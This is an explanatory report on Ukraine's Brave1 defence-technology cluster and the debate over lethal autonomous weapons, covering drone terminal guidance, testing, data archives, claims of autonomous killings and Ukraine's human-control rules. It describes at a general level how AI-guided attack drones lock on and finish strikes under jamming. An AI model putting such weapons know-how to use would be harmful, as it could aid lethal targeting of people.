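# Brave1 and Ukraine in the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons

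## What Brave1 does and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Brave1 is a Ukrainian government organisation that helps companies develop, fund, test and sell military technology, above all drones and the software that runs on them. Six state bodies launched it in April 2023, fourteen months into Russia's full-scale invasion. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a further human decision. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Since 2013, governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict them.

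People on every side of the debate on autonomous weapons now cite Ukraine. They disagree about how much control humans still have over weapons in this war, and about whether Ukraine's example weakens the case for a treaty. Three actors are easy to confuse in this debate. Brave1 funds developers and connects them with the military. The wider Ukrainian state (the ministries and the armed forces) buys weapons and sets the rules for using them. Private firms build the weapons and make claims about what they can do.

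### How a product reaches the front

The Ministry of Digital Transformation came up with the idea for Brave1, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a Marketplace of the Latest Technologies for the Ukrainian Military*. *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023), from Ukraine's Ministry of Economy, lists the other founders as the ministries of economy, defence and strategic industries, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, and the National Security and Defence Council.

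The fullest account of how Brave1 works is Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), which graduate students at Columbia University wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The students ended up admiring Brave1, and some of their figures come from its own staff, so their judgments of its success deserve a little caution. The report describes a civilian agency of about 200 people, still under the Ministry of Digital Transformation, with teams for particular kinds of technology.

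A company submits its product through Brave1's portal. Experts from the ministries and military bodies behind Brave1 then score it on novelty, technical complexity, maturity and potential for mass production. Grant size depends on the score. According to Militarnyi's *From UAH 500 thousand to 8 million*, a developer needed at least 4 points for UAH 500,000 (about $12,000) and at least 7 for the maximum of UAH 8 million. The General Staff sets around 70 priorities for these grants, with drones, ground robots and electronic warfare near the top.

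Grant-holders can then test their products, first in rear areas and later with an army unit whose needs match the system. As few as a quarter of them reach the army unit stage. A Brave1 grant is therefore weak evidence that a weapon is in use, and the cluster's portfolio is an unreliable guide to what Ukraine fields.

Units buy through the Brave1 Market, an online catalogue that opened in April 2025 and a year later carried more than 3,000 products from about 800 manufacturers. They can pay with "ePoints", which since August 2025 they have earned for hits confirmed in DELTA, the army's battlefield-management software, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that more than 400 units have joined and that they ordered over 500,000 drones with ePoints in less than a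 year. The General Staff meets Brave1's leaders every week to adjust the points, which gives the military command a direct say in which hits are rewarded.

Soldiers also review what they buy, and manufacturers act on the reviews. During the battle for the eastern city of Pokrovsk, Russian drone crews switched to radio frequencies that most Ukrainian jammers did not cover. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Columbia students that the unit posted an open request on Brave1 and that new broadband jammers arrived within a month. Artem Moroz, Brave1's head of investor relations, says in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It's Paying Off* that the government is "not just a customer" but a partner that shares data and sits with the founders.

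### What it supplies for AI

In military AI, too, Brave1 is mostly a broker. The Brave1 Market lists 46 AI products made by private firms, according to *Smart weapons* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. They include modules that recognise targets and modules that steer a drone through the end of its attack. One of the firms, The Fourth Law, sells a drone there with its own guidance module for UAH 20,500, about $480. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that price comparable to that of most similar drones without autonomy, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle to buying drones with some autonomy.

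Brave1 also provides combat imagery for training models, which a small firm can hardly collect by itself. *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (Hubina, 2026) reports the launch of the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure computing environment that runs on software from the American company Palantir. Developers who pass a security check can train and test their models there on visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). More than 100 companies have since gained access, the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

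The Ministry of Defence runs its own platform, Avengers Labs, separately from Brave1. It holds 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield, with targets including tanks, artillery and infantry, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. In August 2026 Ukraine agreed to give Britain access to this archive, making it the first foreign partner to get in, as DroneXL (2026) reported. Brave1's Dataroom has so far concentrated on models that recognise Shaheds, for use in machines that destroy other machines. Models trained to recognise infantry can help to kill people, so critics worried about that use have more reason to look at the ministry's archive than at the Dataroom.

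### Terminal guidance, step by step

Most of the small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target by hand while watching live video from the drone's camera. Operators told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for its report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that only 10 to 15 percent of missions with cheap FPV drones succeed. Jamming is a major reason for the failures. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone just before it reaches the target. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and the video can lag by two or three seconds. In an older remark that Euromaidan Press quoted, Max Makarchuk, Brave1's head of AI, said his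 side was already planning for a front line with "no connection between the pilot and UAV".

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, is the main answer so far. The software steers a drone through the last stretch of flight to a target that a person has already chosen. CSIS describes how this works in the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems.

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand. If jamming sets in on the way, a cruise-control mode holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone.
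2. The pilot searches the video, which has an enlarged inset for detail, finds a target and confirms it by eye.
3. The pilot switches on the lock. The software fixes on the selected point in the picture, and the drone's onboard computer takes over the flying.
4. The drone enters the jammer's range and the radio link fails. Camera and computer are both on board, so the drone keeps following the image of the target and completes the attack.

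If the link holds, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank. In The Fourth Law's version, the pilot flips a switch and a red square closes around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

CSIS puts the success rate with such systems at 70 to 80 percent, against 10 to 20 percent without them. It calls this a three- to fourfold gain, though the two ranges are consistent with a gain of up to eightfold. The study is based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. The success rate also overstates precision, since the drone will probably reach the tank but may not hit the part that matters.

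### The September 2026 trial

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 announced what they called the first large trial of guidance modules under a single scenario. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies took part, using multirotor drones of more than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their products for procurement.

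The ministry named no companies and gave no hit rates. The pass mark was not demanding, since a module that hits half the time would pass half the time. In the published scenario, the ministry described a single kind of target and did not mention jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. The test measured whether a drone can hit a moving vehicle, not whether it can tell the right vehicle from the wrong one. The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the underlying figures.

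The organisers did not make clear whether the software or the pilot picked out the vehicle, which is the most important detail for the debate about autonomy. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), the drone had to "independently acquire" the vehicle, which could mean that the software found it unaided or that it kept tracking a vehicle the pilot had marked. The Russian text of the announcement, which Центр журналистских расследований carried as *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026), suggests the second, because its word for the technology, *donavedenie*, means roughly guiding a weapon the rest of the way. The ministry insisted that a human still decides on the strike.

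### Ten levels, and a line somewhere among them

Ukraine has a ten-level scale for introducing automation into its drones, according to Charter 97's *Killer Robots*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report from around the start of 2025. Drones that aim themselves by computer vision were already in use then. Makarchuk said that Ukraine was "moving gradually" and put a technology into mass production only once it had proved useful in practice. That rule is sensible for engineering but does not address human control, and neither Makarchuk's remark nor Charter 97's account of the scale gives a level at which automation should stop increasing.

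The Fourth Law's own road map, which is a private plan and not the state's scale, shows more clearly what moving up the levels of autonomy involves. It starts with terminal guidance, followed by automatic bomb release, after which the pilot takes back control of the drone. The third step is automatic targeting, in which neural networks find and track targets themselves. The last two are navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that with the first three steps in place, a pilot would only need to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. Automatic targeting is the step that changes the drone's legal and moral character, even if its appearance stays the same.

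US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as CSIS reports, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself once someone has switched it on. With terminal guidance, a person selects the target and the drone then engages it by itself, so a drone with only this function falls outside the definition. Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of its own when CSIS did its research, and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned. When the ministry writes of a "fully autonomous mode", as it did about the September trial, it may mean only that the pilot is no longer flying the drone.

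The case is still borderline because the situation can change after the lock. At 80 km/h, the top speed of The Fourth Law's drone, a lock at 500 metres leaves about 22 seconds before the drone reaches a stationary target. A lock at 2 km, the longest range that CSIS reports, leaves about 90 seconds. In that time a soldier may surrender or a civilian car may pull alongside, and if a jammer has cut the link, nobody can call the drone off. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, as defenders of the technology can fairly answer, but the drone, unlike a shell, works out again in each video frame which part of the picture is its target. If the tracking slips from a tank to the tractor behind it, the target changes without any human decision.

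The same training data can also be used for both autonomous weapons and systems that fall outside the definition. The ministry lists two common uses for models from Avengers Labs. In one, an operator acquires the target and the drone corrects its own course at the end. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The second use counts as an autonomous weapon unless that logic includes a pause for human approval, which Ukraine's rules require.

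Some interceptor drones sit between the two. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes one such system, which a developer brought into combat with Brave1's support. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. The drone then flies there, makes the final identification itself and destroys the enemy drone. Few people will object to this when the target is a Shahed, but the same division of labour would be much harder to classify if the target were a truck.

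### The talks in Geneva

States have debated where to draw this line under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular arms because they cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and a Group of Governmental Experts has continued the work since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text that all the others accept. The group ended its 2020 round without a substantive report and again failed to agree on conclusions in 2021. For 2024 and 2025, it was asked to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's draft of November 2024 would prohibit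 the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". If a drone finishes its attack after losing its link to the pilot, whether it could meet that standard would depend largely on what the pilot knew when he locked on to the target.

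## Three views of Ukraine as a laboratory for autonomous weapons

Ukrainian officials have helped make their country known as a laboratory for military AI. Mykhailo Fedorov ran the Ministry of Digital Transformation and then, for the first half of 2026, the Ministry of Defence. Kramer reported in *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile from spring 2026, that Fedorov promoted the war as a test bed for defence companies to attract military technology. In July 2025 Fedorov and the European commissioner Andrius Kubilius announced a programme of technology exchange, start-up funding and battlefield testing, which Fedorov discussed with UNITED24 Media.

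Other writers use the laboratory comparison differently. *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*, an essay in The Cairo Review, calls the country the "first real-time laboratory" for regulating AI in war as well as for deploying it. The evidence for the claim about regulation is thin. The essay describes lawyers and ethicists who vet each Brave1 project but gives no example of a project they changed or stopped, and the national AI road map it praises does not cover military use. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) recalled a prediction by Grégoire Chamayou, who wrote *A Theory of the Drone*, that collecting and analyzing data would become a key part of military tactics. In that sense, Ukraine is valuable as a laboratory because of the data recorded there.

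Officials and developers who call Ukraine a laboratory mostly mean that the country experiments because it has to. Campaigners who use the word mean that armies and companies are learning there how to kill with machines. Some analysts think much of the supposed experiment has not happened yet.

### A country short of soldiers

Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population. In early 2024 Fedorov was already calling ground robots an "asymmetric response" to Russian numbers, according to The Kyiv Independent. Andrei Denysenko, whose start-up builds an unmanned ground vehicle, said that against an enemy with no limit on its resources, "we cannot afford to lose many human lives" (Radio Moldova, *Ukraine develops an army of killing machines. Experts are worried*, relaying a report from The Independent). Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's new AI centre, told the Associated Press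 in April 2026 that AI was a matter of "our survival" and that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy" (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*).

Jamming and attacks on drone pilots add to the pressure for autonomy. Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made Ukrainian drone operators a priority target. A drone that needs no pilot could take off from farther away, according to *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an April 2026 Euromaidan Press report based on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts.

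These pressures justify different degrees of autonomy. A shortage of infantry is a reason to send robots forward, but soldiers can steer them from somewhere safer. Jamming is a reason for terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target that a person has already picked. The need for weapons that pick their own targets is clearest when there are more drones to fly than people to fly them. *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) gives the example of 700 interceptors, which would need 700 pilots without autonomy. The argument from necessity is strongest in this case, where the targets are other drones.

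Optical fibre is another remedy for jamming. Russia began attaching it to drones in 2024, so that the pilot keeps control through a cable that no jammer can block. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said in September 2025 that fibre had turned out "far more effective than AI-based targeting". Fibre has drawbacks, but it keeps a person in control until the drone hits, so a country can beat jamming without autonomous weapons, at least in some places.

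Fedorov's argument for autonomous weapons goes well beyond necessity. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he told Kramer, and countries that have them "will be protected". He expects machines to eventually replace people at the front and fight each other. But as minister he wanted to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000. In the near term, then, the robots would save Ukrainian lives. That is a normal aim for a defence minister, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the robots would make war less deadly.

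### What Zaluzhnyi actually forecast

Euromaidan Press wrote in April 2026 that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief and now its ambassador in London, had predicted that Ukraine must win the race for autonomous weapons "no later than 2027", though his own published words are more cautious.

The year 2027 comes from a November 2024 interview, which The Kyiv Independent summarised in *Use of technological advancements will prevent 'serious' front line breakthrough until 2027*. Zaluzhnyi said that robots had made it impossible for either army to move, and that serious breakthroughs might become possible again around 2027. The remark about machines and killing comes from a foreword he wrote that autumn. In the part that Ukrainska Pravda published the following July as *A technological war of attrition and how to win it*, Zaluzhnyi (2025) wrote that "it is possible" that humans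 will be fully or partly removed from decisions about attacking targets, but he gave no date for this.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's decisive moment* quoted that sentence without the words "it is possible that", under a headline about the need for Ukraine to win by 2027. In September 2025 the same outlet added the year to the sentence itself. By April 2026 the hedged remark about technology was being presented as a race with a deadline.

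The foreword is also weak support for the idea of a decisive race. Zaluzhnyi doubted that either side would have the people or the money for large offensives even once technology allowed them. He expected a long war of attrition, with swarms of cheap drones attacking infrastructure deep inside each country, and he wanted Ukraine to build up its resilience as well as its weapons. This forecast fits poorly with his prediction in a London speech in February 2026 that robots would mean fewer casualties (Chatham House, *Ukrainian ambassador Valerii Zaluzhnyi says future wars will require ‘technological alliances’*, 2026). In the same speech he called for "technological alliances, not treaty articles". He was talking about how countries should combine against Russia, not about arms control, though opponents of a ban might like to borrow the phrase.

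### Fedorov's Army of Robots

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July 2026, and on 26 September Fedorov launched the Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv. He had already used the name in November 2023, when as digital minister he announced an "Army of Robots" without giving details, according to Euromaidan Press' *Minister* (2023). The 2026 version is modelled on the state's Army of Drones programme but is a private-sector project, as Центр журналистских расследований reported in *Экс-министр обороны Федоров объявил о запуске «Армии роботов» и ищет инженеров* (2026).

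Army of Robots aims to replace infantry. Fedorov's goal is to get humanoid robots to the front within six months and to mount an attack without foot soldiers within a year, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*, citing Ukrainska Pravda, reported a further target, that a humanoid should kill a Russian soldier within the first six months. On its website, Army of Robots (2026) calls for "full autonomy: robots that fight, scout, evacuate, and supply".

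The engineering plan is more modest. Fedorov told Forbes Ukraine that he expected a first robot prototype within about a month, according to InternetUA's *Прототип робота для війни буде готовий впродовж місяця, але його потрібно здешивити* (2026). Such machines cost $40,000 to $70,000, and he wants to cut the price to between $10,000 and $20,000 because the army may need tens of thousands of them. The early tasks he listed were reloading a machine gun, changing sensor batteries and launching drones.

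A robot can do all of these without choosing whom to kill. Remote-controlled machines could also carry out an assault without infantry, and by April 2026 Zelenskyy had claimed one successful attack with no human soldiers. Fedorov's two deadlines therefore track how many soldiers leave the front and give little indication of how many decisions pass to machines. InformNapalm, a Ukrainian group of volunteer analysts, suggested measuring instead how many hours of human work in the danger zone the machines replace and how many people in the rear it takes to charge, repair and program them, according to *Федоров представил "Армию роботов"* (Воробьева, 2026).

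Brave1 has no announced part in the venture, and the website does not mention it. Their work overlaps, however, because Fedorov plans to invest in defence companies, run research projects and test the results with the armed forces. Joint tests could involve Brave1 later. The venture is separate from Brave1's own humanoid programme. In the summer of 2026, while Fedorov was still minister, the defence ministry and Brave1 announced a grant competition for humanoid robots, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots*. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said the first ones would be simple. Gwara Media reported that the American company Foundation had sent its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine for evaluation in March, and that such machines are heavy and expensive and often struggle to keep their balance.

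### Digital dehumanisation

Many campaigners would object to an autonomous weapon even if it worked perfectly. Human Rights Watch uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the spread of AI systems that make life-altering decisions about people, for example in policing and border control. It regards autonomous weapons as the most serious case, as Lennon explained in the June 2025 UN News article *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*. Such a weapon turns a person into sensor data, compares the data with a pattern and attacks if the match is close enough. Nobody considers that particular person before the attack, even when the weapon correctly identifies an enemy soldier.

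Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch separately warns that a machine may mistake a wheelchair for a weapon and that facial recognition works badly for some skin colours. Better data and testing could weaken this argument, but not the objection to the procedure itself. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asks who would answer for a war crime, the manufacturer or the person who programmed the algorithm.

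The charge of dehumanisation fits some of what Ukraine is doing. Kramer reported that the defence ministry's training archive includes footage of people running or hiding as attack drones close in. A model could learn from it how people try to escape. Fedorov's aides said the technology focused "for now" mostly on equipment, not soldiers, and Fedorov said "the risks are not as high as you think". Neither remark rules out using the footage to target people later.

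Human control does not guarantee humane treatment either. Lennon's article also describes Russian drone attacks on the Kherson region, which had killed more than 150 civilians. The Russian military operated the drones and mainly targeted non-combatants, and UN-appointed investigators concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity. A machine that attacked only tanks would have been safer for the people of Kherson. Campaigners can answer that investigators can look for the people who ordered the attacks and flew the drones, which would be much harder if no one had chosen the victims.

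### Getting used to it

Campaigners also worry that the war is making killing by machines seem normal. When governments first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, no army was using them in a conflict, and the hope was to agree on rules before one did. In 2026 Fedorov, a former defence minister, promised robot infantry to a packed conference hall. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that two soldiers in Kyiv asked for a photograph with him. This is some evidence that attitudes have shifted, though people may welcome robots that keep soldiers out of danger without wanting robots that choose targets. Some Ukrainian commanders consider Fedorov's ideas fanciful, and people interviewed by Euromaidan Press said that many Ukrainians were wary of autonomous weapons, mainly because of friendly fire.

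Companies benefit from access to the front. A Ukrainian brigade uses drones made by Swift Beat, which is owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the drones can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). In spring 2026 the defence ministry opened its battlefield data to companies from allied countries, on condition that Ukraine receives the models they train on it. About 20 companies had expressed interest when Kramer wrote his profile. Ukraine is hardly a passive test site, since it chose this exchange and gets weapons from it. But its government cannot consent on behalf of everyone the weapons may hit, and the companies can take what they learn to other customers.

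### Cheap weapons and the Russian example

In the report that Radio Moldova relayed, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, said that "cheaper drones will facilitate their proliferation" and that their autonomy would probably increase too. His view is consistent with an estimate by Max Makarchuk, Brave1's head of AI, that a simple AI targeting system adds about $150 to the cost of a drone. Most developers run their models on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. Fedorov's comparison with nuclear weapons fails on this point, because few countries can build a nuclear weapon, but anyone who has the targeting software can copy it onto another cheap computer.

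Other armies are already learning from Ukraine. 404 Media noted that the Pentagon is developing its own ground drones, some of them controlled by AI. The Cairo Review's essay, otherwise favourable to Brave1, warns that foreign buyers of Ukrainian systems may operate under different laws, and recommends export licences and checks on how buyers use the systems.

Defenders of Ukraine's programme reply that Russia and others are developing the same technology anyway, and the evidence largely supports them. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, says that Russian drones can increasingly pursue a target once an operator has set it. Russia may have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and according to LB.ua an analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its own target. Wareham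 herself names the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea as major investors in autonomous weapons, but not Ukraine, and none of those countries would have to stop if Ukraine did.

The reply is weaker on Walsh's worry about who gets the weapons next. An armed group or a poor government cannot match Russia's research budget, but it may be able to buy or copy a finished product. Russia's progress is a good reason for Ukraine to develop and use similar weapons, but it does not by itself justify exporting them or training foreign companies' models on footage of the dead and dying. The organisers of Army of Robots also write that Russia is "quickly copying technologies". If they are right, some of what Ukraine invents will end up in Russian weapons, so the two programmes are not as independent as the word "anyway" implies. Being reduced to a pattern of data by a machine is also no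 less harmful to a person because another country was building the same machine.

### Who gains from the label

Kateryna Bondar, the analyst who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, thinks that Ukraine's weapons are less autonomous than is popularly believed. In March 2025 she said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". Early experience at the front supports her view. Viktor Sakharchuk, whose firm Twist Robotics builds rival systems, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian units began using AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but that most had lost interest by June because a company had sold them cheap kits without training and the guidance did not work. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, said in 2025 that trees confused the software and that it could mistake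 puddles for vehicles.

Ukrainian officials still have good reasons to call their country a laboratory, because they need foreign money and weapons and have data to trade. Britain's defence ministry helps pay for Tsvok's AI centre. Fedorov now also has a private interest. In August 2026 he announced an investment fund for battlefield technology, according to Tech.eu's *Former Ukraine defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov plans new defence tech investment fund* (2026). The next month he launched a company with the backing of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, according to Euromaidan Press' *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*. His predictions about robot warfare now also serve as a pitch to investors. Officials can also have reasons to play down autonomy, as Tsvok may when he speaks to Western partners who dislike the idea of killer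 robots.

Firms use claims of success in Ukraine as advertising. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. He showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each one. Such a percentage normally indicates the model's confidence rather than how often it is right. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the same reporters that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

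Reporters and editors know that killer robots attract readers. The New York Times put them in the headline of Kramer's profile, although he wrote in it that the use of AI in Ukrainian weapons was "still in its infancy". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) concerns a single reported test from around mid-2024. Euromaidan Press followed its article on Zaluzhnyi's supposed deadline with an appeal for donations to promote Ukrainian weapons developers. Campaigners also benefit from alarming stories, because a ban seems more urgent when the weapon is already in use.

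The claims may still be true, and the sceptics' case depends partly on definitions. When Euromaidan Press concluded in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet", it meant weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike, "all in one package". A stationary gun turret that chose its own targets would not meet that definition, but it would be an autonomous weapon under the usual one. In the same article, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said that both sides "already have this capability" but do not use it widely. Bondar's remark is also more than a year and a half old. In July 2026 Fedorov told Kramer that a drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot had been tested in strikes on occupied Crimea, though nobody was yet mass-producing it.

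## What the war shows about human control

Kateryna Bondar's early 2025 study for CSIS is still the most detailed evidence on how much Ukrainian drones do by themselves. She concluded from dozens of interviews, some with manufacturers who sell the weapons, that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield".

That conclusion is narrow because Bondar defined autonomy as the ability to reach a goal with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. A crude machine that picked out and attacked anything warm in a field would not meet that definition but would still be an autonomous weapon. Her more useful finding is that Ukrainian systems "typically" did not find, select and attack targets on their own, which leaves room for exceptions.

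Her examples mostly show people in charge. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. The long-range Lyutyi drone could fly parts of its route by itself, while an operator mainly handled the final approach by hand. One company, ZIR, however, was developing drones that would receive a mission before launch, search a zone without a radio link and destroy what they found there. Its software could recognise infantry, tanks and civilian cars.

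Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so terminal guidance would improve their results by much less than the three- to fourfold gain that Bondar reported overall. Beginners gain the most, and they can learn to use such a system in half an hour to a day. The person choosing the target may now have very little experience, which matters for human control because a day's training in how to lock on to a truck does not teach them to tell an army truck from a farmer's.

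### What has changed since 2025

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A source close to the maker of the Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone, told Janes (2026) that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had received tens of thousands of them by April 2026. But pilots still flew most drones in June 2026, according to *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, Reuters, 2026).

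Automation has gone furthest in air defence. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, described a system that automates 95 percent of the interception process and has worked in combat tests. The figure does not show who decides to attack, since that decision could be in the remaining 5 percent.

Drones that finish an attack by themselves have therefore become much more common since Bondar's study, but there is far less evidence of growth in drones that choose what to attack. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought it plausible that there would be hundreds or thousands of them within a few years.

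### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The best-known evidence that Ukraine has already used drones to kill without human control comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. At a press event that the Ukrainian embassy held in London, he described a battlefield test, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*. New Scientist published the story on 10 June 2026 as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

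By Kokhanovskyy's account, a Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to dev.ua (2026), they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the assigned area for targets. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

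Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* makes clear that Kokhanovskyy did not see any of this himself, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. The inspection flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but on an active front they could not easily show which weapon had done the damage. The date is also slightly doubtful, because Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the summer of 2023 better than mid-2024, when Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack.

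He also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reported two days after the disclosure that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. But he presented the test as a one-off and said that "we never implemented it more widely", which he would have little reason to invent if he were trying to sell drones. The test probably took place in some form, but it is much less certain that the drones killed the two soldiers.

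Even if every detail is correct, the result was poor. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and without video nobody knows what the other drones did. They may have found nothing, missed, or hit something that the inspection flights did not notice. One academic concluded from the test that keeping people in the loop must be more effective militarily too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

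The Ukrainian company Saker had made a similar claim in autumn 2023. It said that its Scout drone could recognise dozens of types of Russian military equipment and attack them without an operator, and that it had already done so on a small scale. That claim also came from the manufacturer and reached the public through New Scientist, and no published footage supported it. The main difference is that Saker talked about finding vehicles and other equipment, while Kokhanovskyy described drones that would attack people too. If Saker's claim was true, Kokhanovskyy's test was not the first autonomous attack of the war, though it may have been the first to target people directly.

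Some later accounts omit this doubt. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. But in August 2026 an AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) said that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. In the same report, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". The experts and Gisel can both be right, because a weapon that attacks radars or vehicles by itself is autonomous even if it is not aimed at people. The Russian drone in LB.ua's report on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station might be such a weapon, although it killed people.

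### A rule that is hard to find

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. This is usually called having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack beforehand. The text of the rule does not appear to be public, and descriptions of it differ. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. Mako's description cannot be literally true, because terminal guidance is AI used in the final stage and the ministry recommends it for procurement.

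The legal status of the rule is just as unclear. The UNITED24 Media article that reports it also states that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" for deploying autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the rule is an internal instruction or a settled practice, but an army can change either quickly and without a public vote. In March 2025 Bondar told GZERO Media that there was no legislation or regulation, only a white paper from the Ministry of Digital Transformation with no legal force. The armed forces have also approved a concept for using AI. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* covers target recognition and testing at the front but does not mention human approval.

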